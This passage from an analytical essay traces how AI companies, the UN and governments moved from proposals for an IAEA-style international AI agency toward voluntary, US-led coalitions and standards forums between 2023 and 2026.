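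In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that the search for a single agency had faded less than a year after OpenAI's essay, because AI raised too many different problems and involved too many kinds of organizations and people.

The UN released *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of its High-level Advisory Body on AI, on 19 September 2024. The report says the body considered recommending an international agency but was not "currently" doing so, because nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and because member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The body also limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

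They also doubted the usual comparisons. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected weapons made with AI to be neither. CERN seemed a better model for sharing resources, but they thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics does.

In place of an agency, the board made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel
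2. a policy dialogue twice a year
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network to train people in countries with little AI expertise
5. a global fund
6. a framework for training data
7. a small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General

None of the seven would inspect a company. Member states would share serious incidents voluntarily.

The members did say that something stronger might be justified if developers were about to build systems that nobody could control or contain, if someone released systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if systems showed signs of superintelligence. They saw no such signs in the systems of 2024. For that case they sketched an agency that would set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses.

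The board's position on timing is close to Altman's, since it would consider an agency only when systems far beyond those on sale were expected. But it warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for the threat to emerge, and the only preparation it proposed for an inspectorate was asking the scientific panel to keep watch.

The board received more than 250 written submissions from organisations and individuals. In explaining why it rejected an agency, it mentioned the lack of a case for one and the reluctance of states, but no company's view, so the explanation does not show whether OpenAI, Google or Microsoft argued to the board for or against an agency. OpenAI was well placed to make the missing case, since it had proposed the idea, one of its executives sat on the board, and it knew more than almost any government about the systems an inspector would have to examine.

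### Microsoft's network of national regulators

Microsoft published its own plan while the UN board was still working. In October 2023 it invited specialists on international institutions, including the IAEA, CERN and the bodies that oversee world finance, to a workshop at its headquarters near Seattle. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) contains their case studies, preceded by a long chapter on what the company thought governments should do. It is probably the most detailed proposal for international oversight that a leading AI company issued under its own name in these two years. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Crampton, who was then on the UN board, summarised it in May 2024 in *Global governance* (Smith and Crampton, 2024).

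Microsoft concluded that governments should ask which jobs need doing, such as setting standards or monitoring risks, rather than which existing institution to use as a model. Governments could then spread those jobs over several bodies. The UN board's report makes almost the same point. Crampton's double role may account for the similarity, but the influence could have run in either direction, since the board's interim report had already taken this position in December 2023, two months after Microsoft's workshop.

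For the most serious dangers, such as AI that helps someone make biological weapons, the plan has three parts. First, the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries were setting up would agree on safety tests and on the threshold at which they apply. Microsoft noted that governments had already set different thresholds, with an American executive order requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It expected that compute thresholds would need revision and that direct tests of capability would support or replace them.

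Second, a developer would notify its home government before training a model above the threshold. Governments would then share this information with one another under an international agreement.

Third, governments would license the companies that rent out computing power. These cloud providers would have to identify customers who use enormous amounts of compute, as banks must identify customers who move large sums. They would check that each such customer had notified its government and passed the required tests. They would also report the customer to their own government, so that officials could compare these reports with developers' notifications and find any developer that had not filed one.

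| Question | Microsoft's 2024 plan |
|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models above a threshold that the safety institutes would set, and the cloud companies serving them |
| Who belongs? | Countries that join an agreement, beginning with those that have safety institutes |
| What may it inspect? | Models, through tests by the home government or assessors accredited by the institutes |
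| What may it stop? | The home government could withhold approval, and cloud companies could then not serve the developer |
| How does it find cheating? | By comparing developers' notices with cloud companies' reports |
| Who pays, and who hosts it? | No new body; national institutes do the work |
| What is the first step, and when? | Regular meetings of the institutes, linked to the AI summits in Korea and France; no date for licences |

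Microsoft's plan answers more of the seven questions than OpenAI's essay did. Like the aviation system, it would leave each government to police its own companies under shared standards. Microsoft said home-government oversight would "likely address concerns many countries may have" about inspections that leak sensitive information. Because no foreign inspector would enter an American data centre, the plan is much easier for Washington to accept, but Beijing has little reason to rely on it. Microsoft listed institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada, along with the EU's AI Office, but none in China.

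The method for catching cheats also depends on one company training a model on another company's computers, as OpenAI did on Microsoft's. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would file both the developer's notice and the cloud company's report. A government that wanted to hide a project could leave both documents out of the exchange.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to like some of this. It is one of the largest cloud companies, and it could meet the costs of a licence more easily than a small competitor. But the plan would also require Microsoft to get a licence, which a government could refuse, and that is more than OpenAI had offered in the essay. Like OpenAI, Microsoft wrote mostly that governments "could" do these things and set no date for the binding parts.

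### California's bill for the largest models

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made a version of these ideas compulsory for developers. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and some costly adaptations of them. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* summarised the bill as requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut a system down. The version the legislature passed in late August also required a written safety plan, protected whistleblowers, and gave developers 72 hours to report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had suggested in May.

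The bill came closer than any other American proposal of the time to the list of powers in OpenAI's essay.

| Power in the 2023 essay | EU AI Act, most capable models | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of capability or resources | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Inspect systems | The Commission may evaluate a model | The attorney general could obtain safety plans and audit reports |
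| Require audits | No routine outside audit | A yearly independent audit from 2026 |
| Test for safety | Tests by the developer | Tests by the developer before release |
| Limit deployment | The Commission may restrict or withdraw a model | No release if the risk of mass casualties or similar harm was unreasonable |
| Set security requirements | Yes | Yes, from before training began |

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely and the intent behind some provisions. His main argument was that the federal government should set such rules, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and the expertise lies in federal agencies such as the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. He said states would compete with those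 agencies for scarce specialists, and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He argued that a single federal framework would help the United States lead the development of global standards and stay ahead of China. Kwon also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, because Kwon objected to the attorney general and a new state board enforcing the safety plans but didn't argue that any particular duty was wrong or unworkable. Wiener also pointed out that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, which weakens the warning about companies leaving.

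OpenAI's argument for federal regulation has merit. Only the federal government holds the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, and other countries negotiate with Washington, not Sacramento. The essay had also referred to countries, not individual states, adopting rules. A company could sincerely want an international agency, believe it had to be built on federal law, and oppose SB 1047 for that reason.

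Kwon cited federal measures that OpenAI supported, including an executive order, voluntary commitments and three bills. One bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have given researchers access to computing resources, and the third would have paid for AI education, but none of them would have required a company to get a licence or pass a test before releasing a model. The executive order did require reports from developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but a new president could revoke it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

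Fifteen months before Kwon's letter, Altman had asked the Senate for a federal agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Blumenthal and Hawley, two of the senators who questioned him, published an outline for a licensing law in September 2023. Kwon's letter does not mention licences or the senators' outline. It cites the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration as evidence that Washington was already coordinating on AI safety. It does not mention the international agency OpenAI had called for.

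OpenAI also could not use the essay's argument for sparing smaller models, because SB 1047 did not cover them. The bill's compute threshold was about five times outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, so it applied largely to future models, as the essay had wanted. OpenAI's opposition to the bill does not prove that it had given up on an agency. But when California's legislature proposed binding rules for roughly the systems that the essay said needed them, OpenAI asked for federal legislation instead, and the federal measures it supported contained no such rules.

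Google also opposed the bill, as did many others besides OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) described "a chorus of tech leaders and politicians" against it, and Kwon cited opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

Anthropic instead offered support in July if the legislature made changes, including dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of them. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Amodei also preferred federal rules, but he did not think this was enough reason to oppose a state law while Congress had passed nothing comparable. His letter weakens any claim that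 a frontier company could not operate under the bill, although Anthropic had first negotiated changes that weakened it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, ten days after the UN board published its report. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act, and so did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous and a large one might do only harmless work. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to an international authority that selects systems by the compute they use, as Altman and his co-authors had suggested.

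## The turn to a US-led coalition, mid-2024 to 2025

On 25 July 2024, four weeks before OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in *The Washington Post*. In it, he argued that the United States and its allies should take the leading role he had once suggested for an international agency. Anthropic's chief executive and Google adopted similar language over the next seven months. Neither OpenAI nor Google asked for an inspectorate in the formal requests they sent to the White House in March 2025.

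### Altman's article in *The Washington Post*

Altman offered his readers two futures. Either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would take the lead and use AI to cement their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries and gave it four tasks:

1. Protect model weights and training data from theft.
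2. Build many more data centres and power plants.
3. Settle the rules on chip exports and foreign investment.
4. Find new ways for the world to agree on norms for developing AI safely.

Altman mentioned the IAEA in only one sentence, under the fourth task. He recalled that he had spoken about creating something like it, "but that is just one potential model". He then described two others. One would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were building. It would also create an investment fund to help countries buy computing power if they promised to follow "democratic AI protocols".

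The other model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses so that a web address leads to the same place everywhere. The US government set it up in 1998 and supervised it under contract until 2016, so it suits a country that wants to found an institution by itself and share control later. But ICANN has no inspectors. It can enforce its rules because almost nobody can reach a domain that is missing from its central list, whereas a company can train a dangerous model without being on any such list.

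Altman still wanted to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He also wanted a role for poorer countries that earlier global institutions had left out. But the first three tasks were meant to keep the coalition ahead of China, so members would be talking to China as a rival. The IAEA, by contrast, included the Soviet Union from the start, in the middle of the Cold War.

The article was less of a reversal than it looks, because in his 2023 testimony Altman had already offered American control of the chip supply chain as a substitute for a world organisation. By 2024 that fallback had become the main plan. He no longer mentioned superintelligence, a threshold, audits or a power to limit deployment. He kept only the IAEA's name and, in the investment fund, something like the agency's job of helping members get the technology.

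In an interview the day before, Altman told Axios that the democratic world needed "to win here" and that Washington wasn't treating AI seriously enough. He also wanted state governments to do more on data centres, power and water. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found in the article a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. That reading seems fair, since all four tasks either help AI companies or leave the rules for someone else to work out.

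### Amodei's "entente"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the case for a coalition more fully that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's benefits. He called his plan an "entente strategy," a term he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and to offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

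Amodei compared the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civil nuclear technology, which led to the creation of the IAEA. But Eisenhower wanted a body that the Soviet Union could join, and the nuclear bargain that followed included inspections to check that countries kept their side. Amodei didn't explain how the coalition would find out whether a country had given up competing. A government could accept the medicines and keep a secret training programme, much as Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while under IAEA inspection.

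Amodei called the plan his "current guess" and acknowledged that a lead might be temporary. He supported it because he thought AI could help autocrats at least as much as democrats, through propaganda and surveillance, so democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived. He thought success might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

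Supporters took this to mean that speed was essential. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, wanted the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force to implement the strategy within months. He thought Beijing could have the benefits if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India, and that AI could then defeat Chinese censorship. He acknowledged that this depended on democracies securing a monopoly over the most powerful AI. Beijing would have strong reason to prevent such a monopoly, particularly if the offer included a plan to change its system of government.

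Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month moratorium, said that regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, the strategy was "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests".

The disagreement is about which danger is greater. If the main danger is an autocracy having the best AI, a coalition that builds it first has achieved most of its purpose. If the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, the winner's nationality matters much less, and "scaling quickly", one of the methods Amodei listed for the coalition, makes matters worse. A lead could still help with control if the coalition used it to slow down and test its systems, since a developer with no close rival can delay without falling behind. But each month of delay shortens the lead, and Amodei didn't say how much of it the coalition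 should be willing to give up.

The change went beyond company executives. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Eric Schmidt had joined Amodei in signing the 2023 proposal for an expert panel, but fourteen months later they had a different priority. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow et al., 2024), which they wrote with Zelikow and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, urged the United States to work with its allies "to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. An expert panel and an alliance can coexist, but it is harder for governments to share evidence with a rival while trying to cut off its chips.

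### Google's turn, signed by Hassabis

Google made the same move on 4 February 2025, when it rewrote its AI principles and dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. James Manyika and Hassabis wrote the announcement, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Manyika had co-chaired the UN advisory board that decided in September 2024 not to recommend an international agency.

In Google's *Responsible AI*, the two men described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security". They promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but did not mention an international institution for AI.

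Hassabis gave his reasons in an interview, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models had become widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google had a duty to help where it was especially able to. His examples were defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

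That position is reasonable for a company, but it fits badly with a CERN for AI. CERN's ban on military work made it easier for governments to share a laboratory with countries they didn't fully trust. A developer that considers support for national security part of its job would have to keep that work outside the joint project or persuade the other members to accept it. Hassabis made clear in Paris the same month that he still wanted international rules for AI.

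### What OpenAI and Google asked of the White House

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a new policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House science office then invited proposals for an AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. OpenAI and Google both dated theirs 13 March. The two submissions are better evidence than speeches because in them the companies told their own government what they wanted it to do.

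Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked on the company's behalf for a "voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Participating companies would share what they knew about risks and could test models on secure federal premises. In return they would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such rules and counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

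In his letter on SB 1047, Kwon had asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. Seven months later, OpenAI told federal officials that participation should be "purely voluntary and optional". Together, the two requests would have left American developers with no binding safety rules for frontier models at either level.

Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. It complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It proposed voluntary tests for the major dangers, led by the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST. Other countries would then accept the results of tests a developer had done with its home government, on the principle of "test once, run everywhere".

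Google's proposal resembles Microsoft's 2024 plan, but it has no licences for cloud providers and no way to catch developers who fail to notify their government. Google also wanted the United States to resist foreign rules, and wrote that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. Hassabis's IAEA-style monitor would be hard to run without a checkpoint of that kind.

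Google and OpenAI disagreed somewhat on export controls. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a rule sorting countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Google thought the rule burdened American cloud companies disproportionately. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and remove the caps on how much computing power countries could buy. Under its proposal, China and a few countries aligned with it would remain barred, and allies would coordinate bans on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

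For middle-tier countries, which had let chips leak to China, Lehane suggested building security features into the hardware to prevent diversion. This was the closest either company came to proposing verification. Researchers had proposed similar features for a treaty, but under OpenAI's proposal the US government would use them to check on foreign customers, not American developers.

OpenAI proposed one new international arrangement, a "Compact for AI" among American allies and partners. Its members would get easier access to capital and supply chains and agree on common standards for protecting data centres. Lehane hoped it could grow into a worldwide network to compete with China's infrastructure alliances. Google preferred existing forums, such as the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD, where it wanted the US government to promote American values.

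Neither company asked for an inspectorate.

| Question | OpenAI, March 2025 | Google, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | American companies that volunteer | Developers of models with abilities critical to national security |
| Who belongs? | US allies and partners | "Aligned countries" that accept one another's tests |
| What may it inspect? | What companies choose to share; foreign models, for back doors | Models, in narrow tests by the developer's own government |
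| What may it stop? | Chip sales to China and its allies; nothing at home | No answer |
| How does it find cheating? | Checks for diverted chips; none on developers | No answer |
| Who pays, and who hosts it? | The Commerce Department, for the testing | The Commerce Department and NIST |
| What is the first step, and when? | A voluntary federal framework; no date | Voluntary tests and shared standards; no date |

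In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) compared the submissions and noted that the biggest American companies "don't all want the same things". Anthropic, for instance, pressed for tighter controls on chip exports than Google did. However, they disagreed over how to stay ahead of China, and none of these companies proposed bringing China into a common system.

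### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked it to license powerful models. He appeared with Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Microsoft's Brad Smith at a Commerce Committee hearing whose title began "Winning the AI Race". When senators asked how requiring government approval before release would affect that race, he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

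He also resisted milder measures. According to Tech Policy Press, he "repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation". Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, called standards a "code word for regulation". IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that Altman suggested the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails itself. In 2023 he had wanted a federal agency to set standards and outside experts to audit companies against them.

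Altman may have been consistent in opposing approvals in 2025, because he had meant the licences he proposed in 2023 only for models approaching AGI and could still favour them later. But OpenAI had told the White House in March that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI, which implied that the time for licences was getting nearer. Altman (2025) also called AGI "a weakly defined term" in his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, and a legislature would struggle to write a licensing law around such a term.

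The senators' attitude had changed too. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described them as largely friendly and deferential. Senators were also friendly in 2023, but they were asking how to control AI companies. thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose main guess was that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". If so, Altman's 2023 testimony is also weaker evidence of what he believed, because licensing fitted the mood of that hearing.

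OpenAI later got roughly the voluntary arrangement it had requested. In a September 2026 interview with Axios, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

### Brockman's political fund

Congress did not enact the exemption from state laws in 2025. That summer's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In August a political fund called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and Altman's co-author on the 2023 essay.

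Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its organisers wanted a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws, and planned to support or oppose candidates in the November 2026 elections on that basis. The fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of that.

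The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to write safety plans and report serious incidents. Those duties are much lighter than the inspections and limits on deployment in the 2023 essay. As with SB 1047, a supporter of the essay could still object that such rules should be national. But the fund's organisers wanted a national framework that would replace state laws, and they did not promise that it would contain licences, audits or tests.

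The money was Brockman's own, and OpenAI has distanced itself from the fund, so the donations can't be counted as OpenAI's policy. They are better evidence about Brockman, who signed an essay saying that the most powerful AI would need inspectors. His largest known contribution to AI policy since then has gone to a campaign against one of the few American legislators to get binding rules for such systems passed.

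### Paris, New York and Shanghai

Over the same months, governments were turning away from the idea of a world authority. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a joint statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Axios noted that critics had already faulted the statement for lacking enforceable commitments. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain's objection was partly the opposite, that the statement did too little to clarify global governance or address national security.

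The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, adopted much of what the companies had asked for. It called for exporting American AI systems to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It kept a testing role for the Commerce Department's former AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

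Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. China emphasised shared development, open technology and help for poorer countries, which corresponds to the half of the IAEA's work that spreads nuclear technology. China did not propose that the organisation's staff inspect anyone's models, including its own.

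On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The White House was therefore willing to use AI to help verify a treaty, though it would not accept one that subjected American AI to verification by others.

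By the end of 2025, the United States and China each wanted to organise other countries around its own technology. An American coalition and a Chinese organisation could both set useful standards for their members, but neither would be able to inspect the other's laboratories, and those inspections matter most in a race between the two countries.

### Did the companies drop the idea, or did Washington?

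The companies may have stopped calling for an international agency because the idea no longer helped them, or because the government they had to persuade had ruled it out.

The dates support the first reading for 2024. Altman reduced the IAEA to "one potential model" in July of that year, six months before Trump took office. The Biden administration was building an AI safety institute, and that November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. It had not offered to let foreign inspectors into American companies, but it was likely the friendliest audience a proposal for international oversight would get. Altman called instead for a coalition to win the AI race, and OpenAI opposed the California bill within weeks.

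The second reading is stronger for 2025. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had been "knocking down or reshaping" the previous administration's safety policies and had made beating China a major priority. A company that answered a request for ideas on American dominance by proposing a UN-linked inspectorate would probably have achieved nothing and annoyed the people who decide on export licences and government contracts. Lehane opened his submission by quoting Trump's executive order, and both he and Google quoted Vance's Paris speech approvingly, clearly with their audience in mind.

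Fear of annoying the White House explains why the companies left the agency out, but not why Lehane sought protection from state safety rules or why Google asked Washington to discourage other governments from checking models during development. The companies could have kept quiet about the IAEA and still supported mandatory domestic testing, which the 2023 essay had put ahead of any agency. They chose to ask for less regulation than a sceptical government might have accepted, since the administration kept CAISI and its testing role anyway.

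The executives and their companies also didn't always take the same position. Hassabis was still describing his research hub and monitor that February and April, but Google's submission in between mentioned neither. This suggests that he hadn't given up the idea, but that Google had never been prepared to ask a government for it. Altman took up the IAEA comparison again in Delhi in February 2026, when Trump was still president and five months after Kratsios's statement to the Security Council, so the administration's hostility can't fully explain why OpenAI had left the comparison out the year before.

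## The proposal returns as a US-led body, February to July 2026

Altman revived the IAEA comparison on 19 February 2026, in a speech to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. By mid-July he and Hassabis had each published a plan for a new US-led body to oversee frontier models.

### One sentence in Delhi

Altman mentioned the IAEA in a single sentence near the end of his speech. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he spent most of the speech on how fast AI was improving and who should control it. He thought early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and he wanted many people and countries to share the technology because centralising it "in one company or country could lead to ruin". He then said that AI urgently needed regulation and that "the world may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of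 AI". An AFP report carried by The Standard put this idea in its second sentence.

Altman left out the inspections, audits and limits on deployment he had listed in 2023. He added one requirement, that the body be able to respond rapidly when circumstances change. The IAEA is a poor model for this, since it got its Additional Protocol only six years after the Gulf War exposed the need for one. An AI agency could move faster only if its members had given it strong powers in advance, which governments are especially reluctant to do.

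In 2023 he had written that the world would "eventually" need an agency for superintelligence, after companies and then countries had adopted its rules. If superintelligence was a couple of years off, as he now forecast, governments had less time to create the agency than CERN's founders had needed. In Delhi he did not propose a first step or a date.

### Lehane's offer to include China

On 13 May, hours before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, Lehane was asked about the summit and said OpenAI would support a global governance body that the United States led and China joined, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He told reporters there was an opportunity to "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate". He compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI, the US Commerce Department's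 testing centre, with other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*.

This partly answered the question of membership, which OpenAI's 2023 essay did not address. It was also a change from March 2025, when Lehane proposed a compact of American allies to compete with China. Linking existing institutes would also be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

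But CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same month and already had them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Lehane's network would need further arrangements before American and Chinese testers could examine models from each other's countries.

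It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept China as a member. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, thought the United States and China might agree on cybersecurity standards because neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI. He expected limited results because each country still had to protect itself from the other.

### The lunch at Évian

In June the US government gave its allies a new reason to want an agreement. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Less than two weeks later, the administration used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Anthropic spent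 two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to the Axios article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

The models were still unavailable abroad on 17 June, when AI executives had lunch with G7 leaders at Évian in France. Altman sat between Trump and Egypt's president and was the first executive to speak, an OpenAI official told Semafor (*AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). Lehane said afterwards that the leaders and companies were "coalescing" around a forum where "the different democratic countries" could try to agree on standards. He hoped this would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

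Five weeks earlier Lehane had included China. He may only have been describing the guests, since the G7 had invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea but not China. But in July he still called the future framework "democratic" and did not mention Chinese membership.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. Leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China, created the board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators. It cannot force countries to follow its recommendations, so it is a much weaker model than the authority proposed in OpenAI's essay.

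Tom Wheeler's Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis as calling for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei asked the governments not to splinter. Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

Lehane's claim of broad agreement is his company's account of a lunch with politicians. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including one on protecting children online, but Tanner and colleagues describe no forum for frontier AI among the outcomes. The leaders' discussions of AI centred on supply chains, computing infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

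### Access in place of inspection

Altman published his version in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, proposing "a US-led international forum" that would set accepted standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". The forum would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would take part. Altman cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents, and said the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs".

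Making access conditional was the main addition. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026), a Greek newspaper's summary of the article, sets out the arrangement:

1. A government joins by accepting the common safety rules.
2. Companies operating in that country go through regular certification.
3. Countries and companies that comply can use the most advanced models, and others cannot.

Under Altman's forum, a government that broke the rules would lose access to models that its hospitals, banks and army might depend on. It would have reason to comply as long as it gained more from those models' advantage over the next best ones than from breaking the rules. Nuclear inspectors have to look for material that a state may be hiding, because a state that wants a bomb gains by cheating. The forum would also need to detect cheating, but certifying a company that wants to keep its supply is easier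 than searching a country for a secret data centre.

The IAEA began in much the same way, tying inspections to its help, so a country that didn't need the help escaped inspection. Altman's forum has the same gap, which may leave out China, the country it most needs to cover. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that China has about 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against roughly 75 percent for the United States. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems. A government that can use a model of that quality without accepting American rules gives up little by staying out of the forum.

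The incentive also does little to restrain the companies that make the models, since OpenAI, for example, can't lose access to its own system. To restrain a developer, the forum would need a different penalty, perhaps a ban on selling to member countries, which member governments would have to enforce. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question" because developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Altman wanted the forum to guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", but companies race during training, before there is a finished model to withhold.

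Wheeler urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer on condition that the standards were enforceable and that governments and civil society helped write them. He cited as one precedent the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering and which can blacklist countries in the financial markets. The precedent supports Altman's mechanism, since it shows that exclusion can work without a large staff of inspectors. But countries fear the blacklist because so much of world finance acts on it, and a ban on American AI would be weaker if a banned country could download a good Chinese model instead.

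Access could be a good incentive for poorer countries. When the UN consulted governments, companies and others before its first global dialogue on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most of the others chose safety. But buying access to an American model gives a country little capacity of its own. The UN's scientific panel reported that the gap between countries comes from differences in access and also in their ability to influence how AI develops, including their infrastructure and talent.

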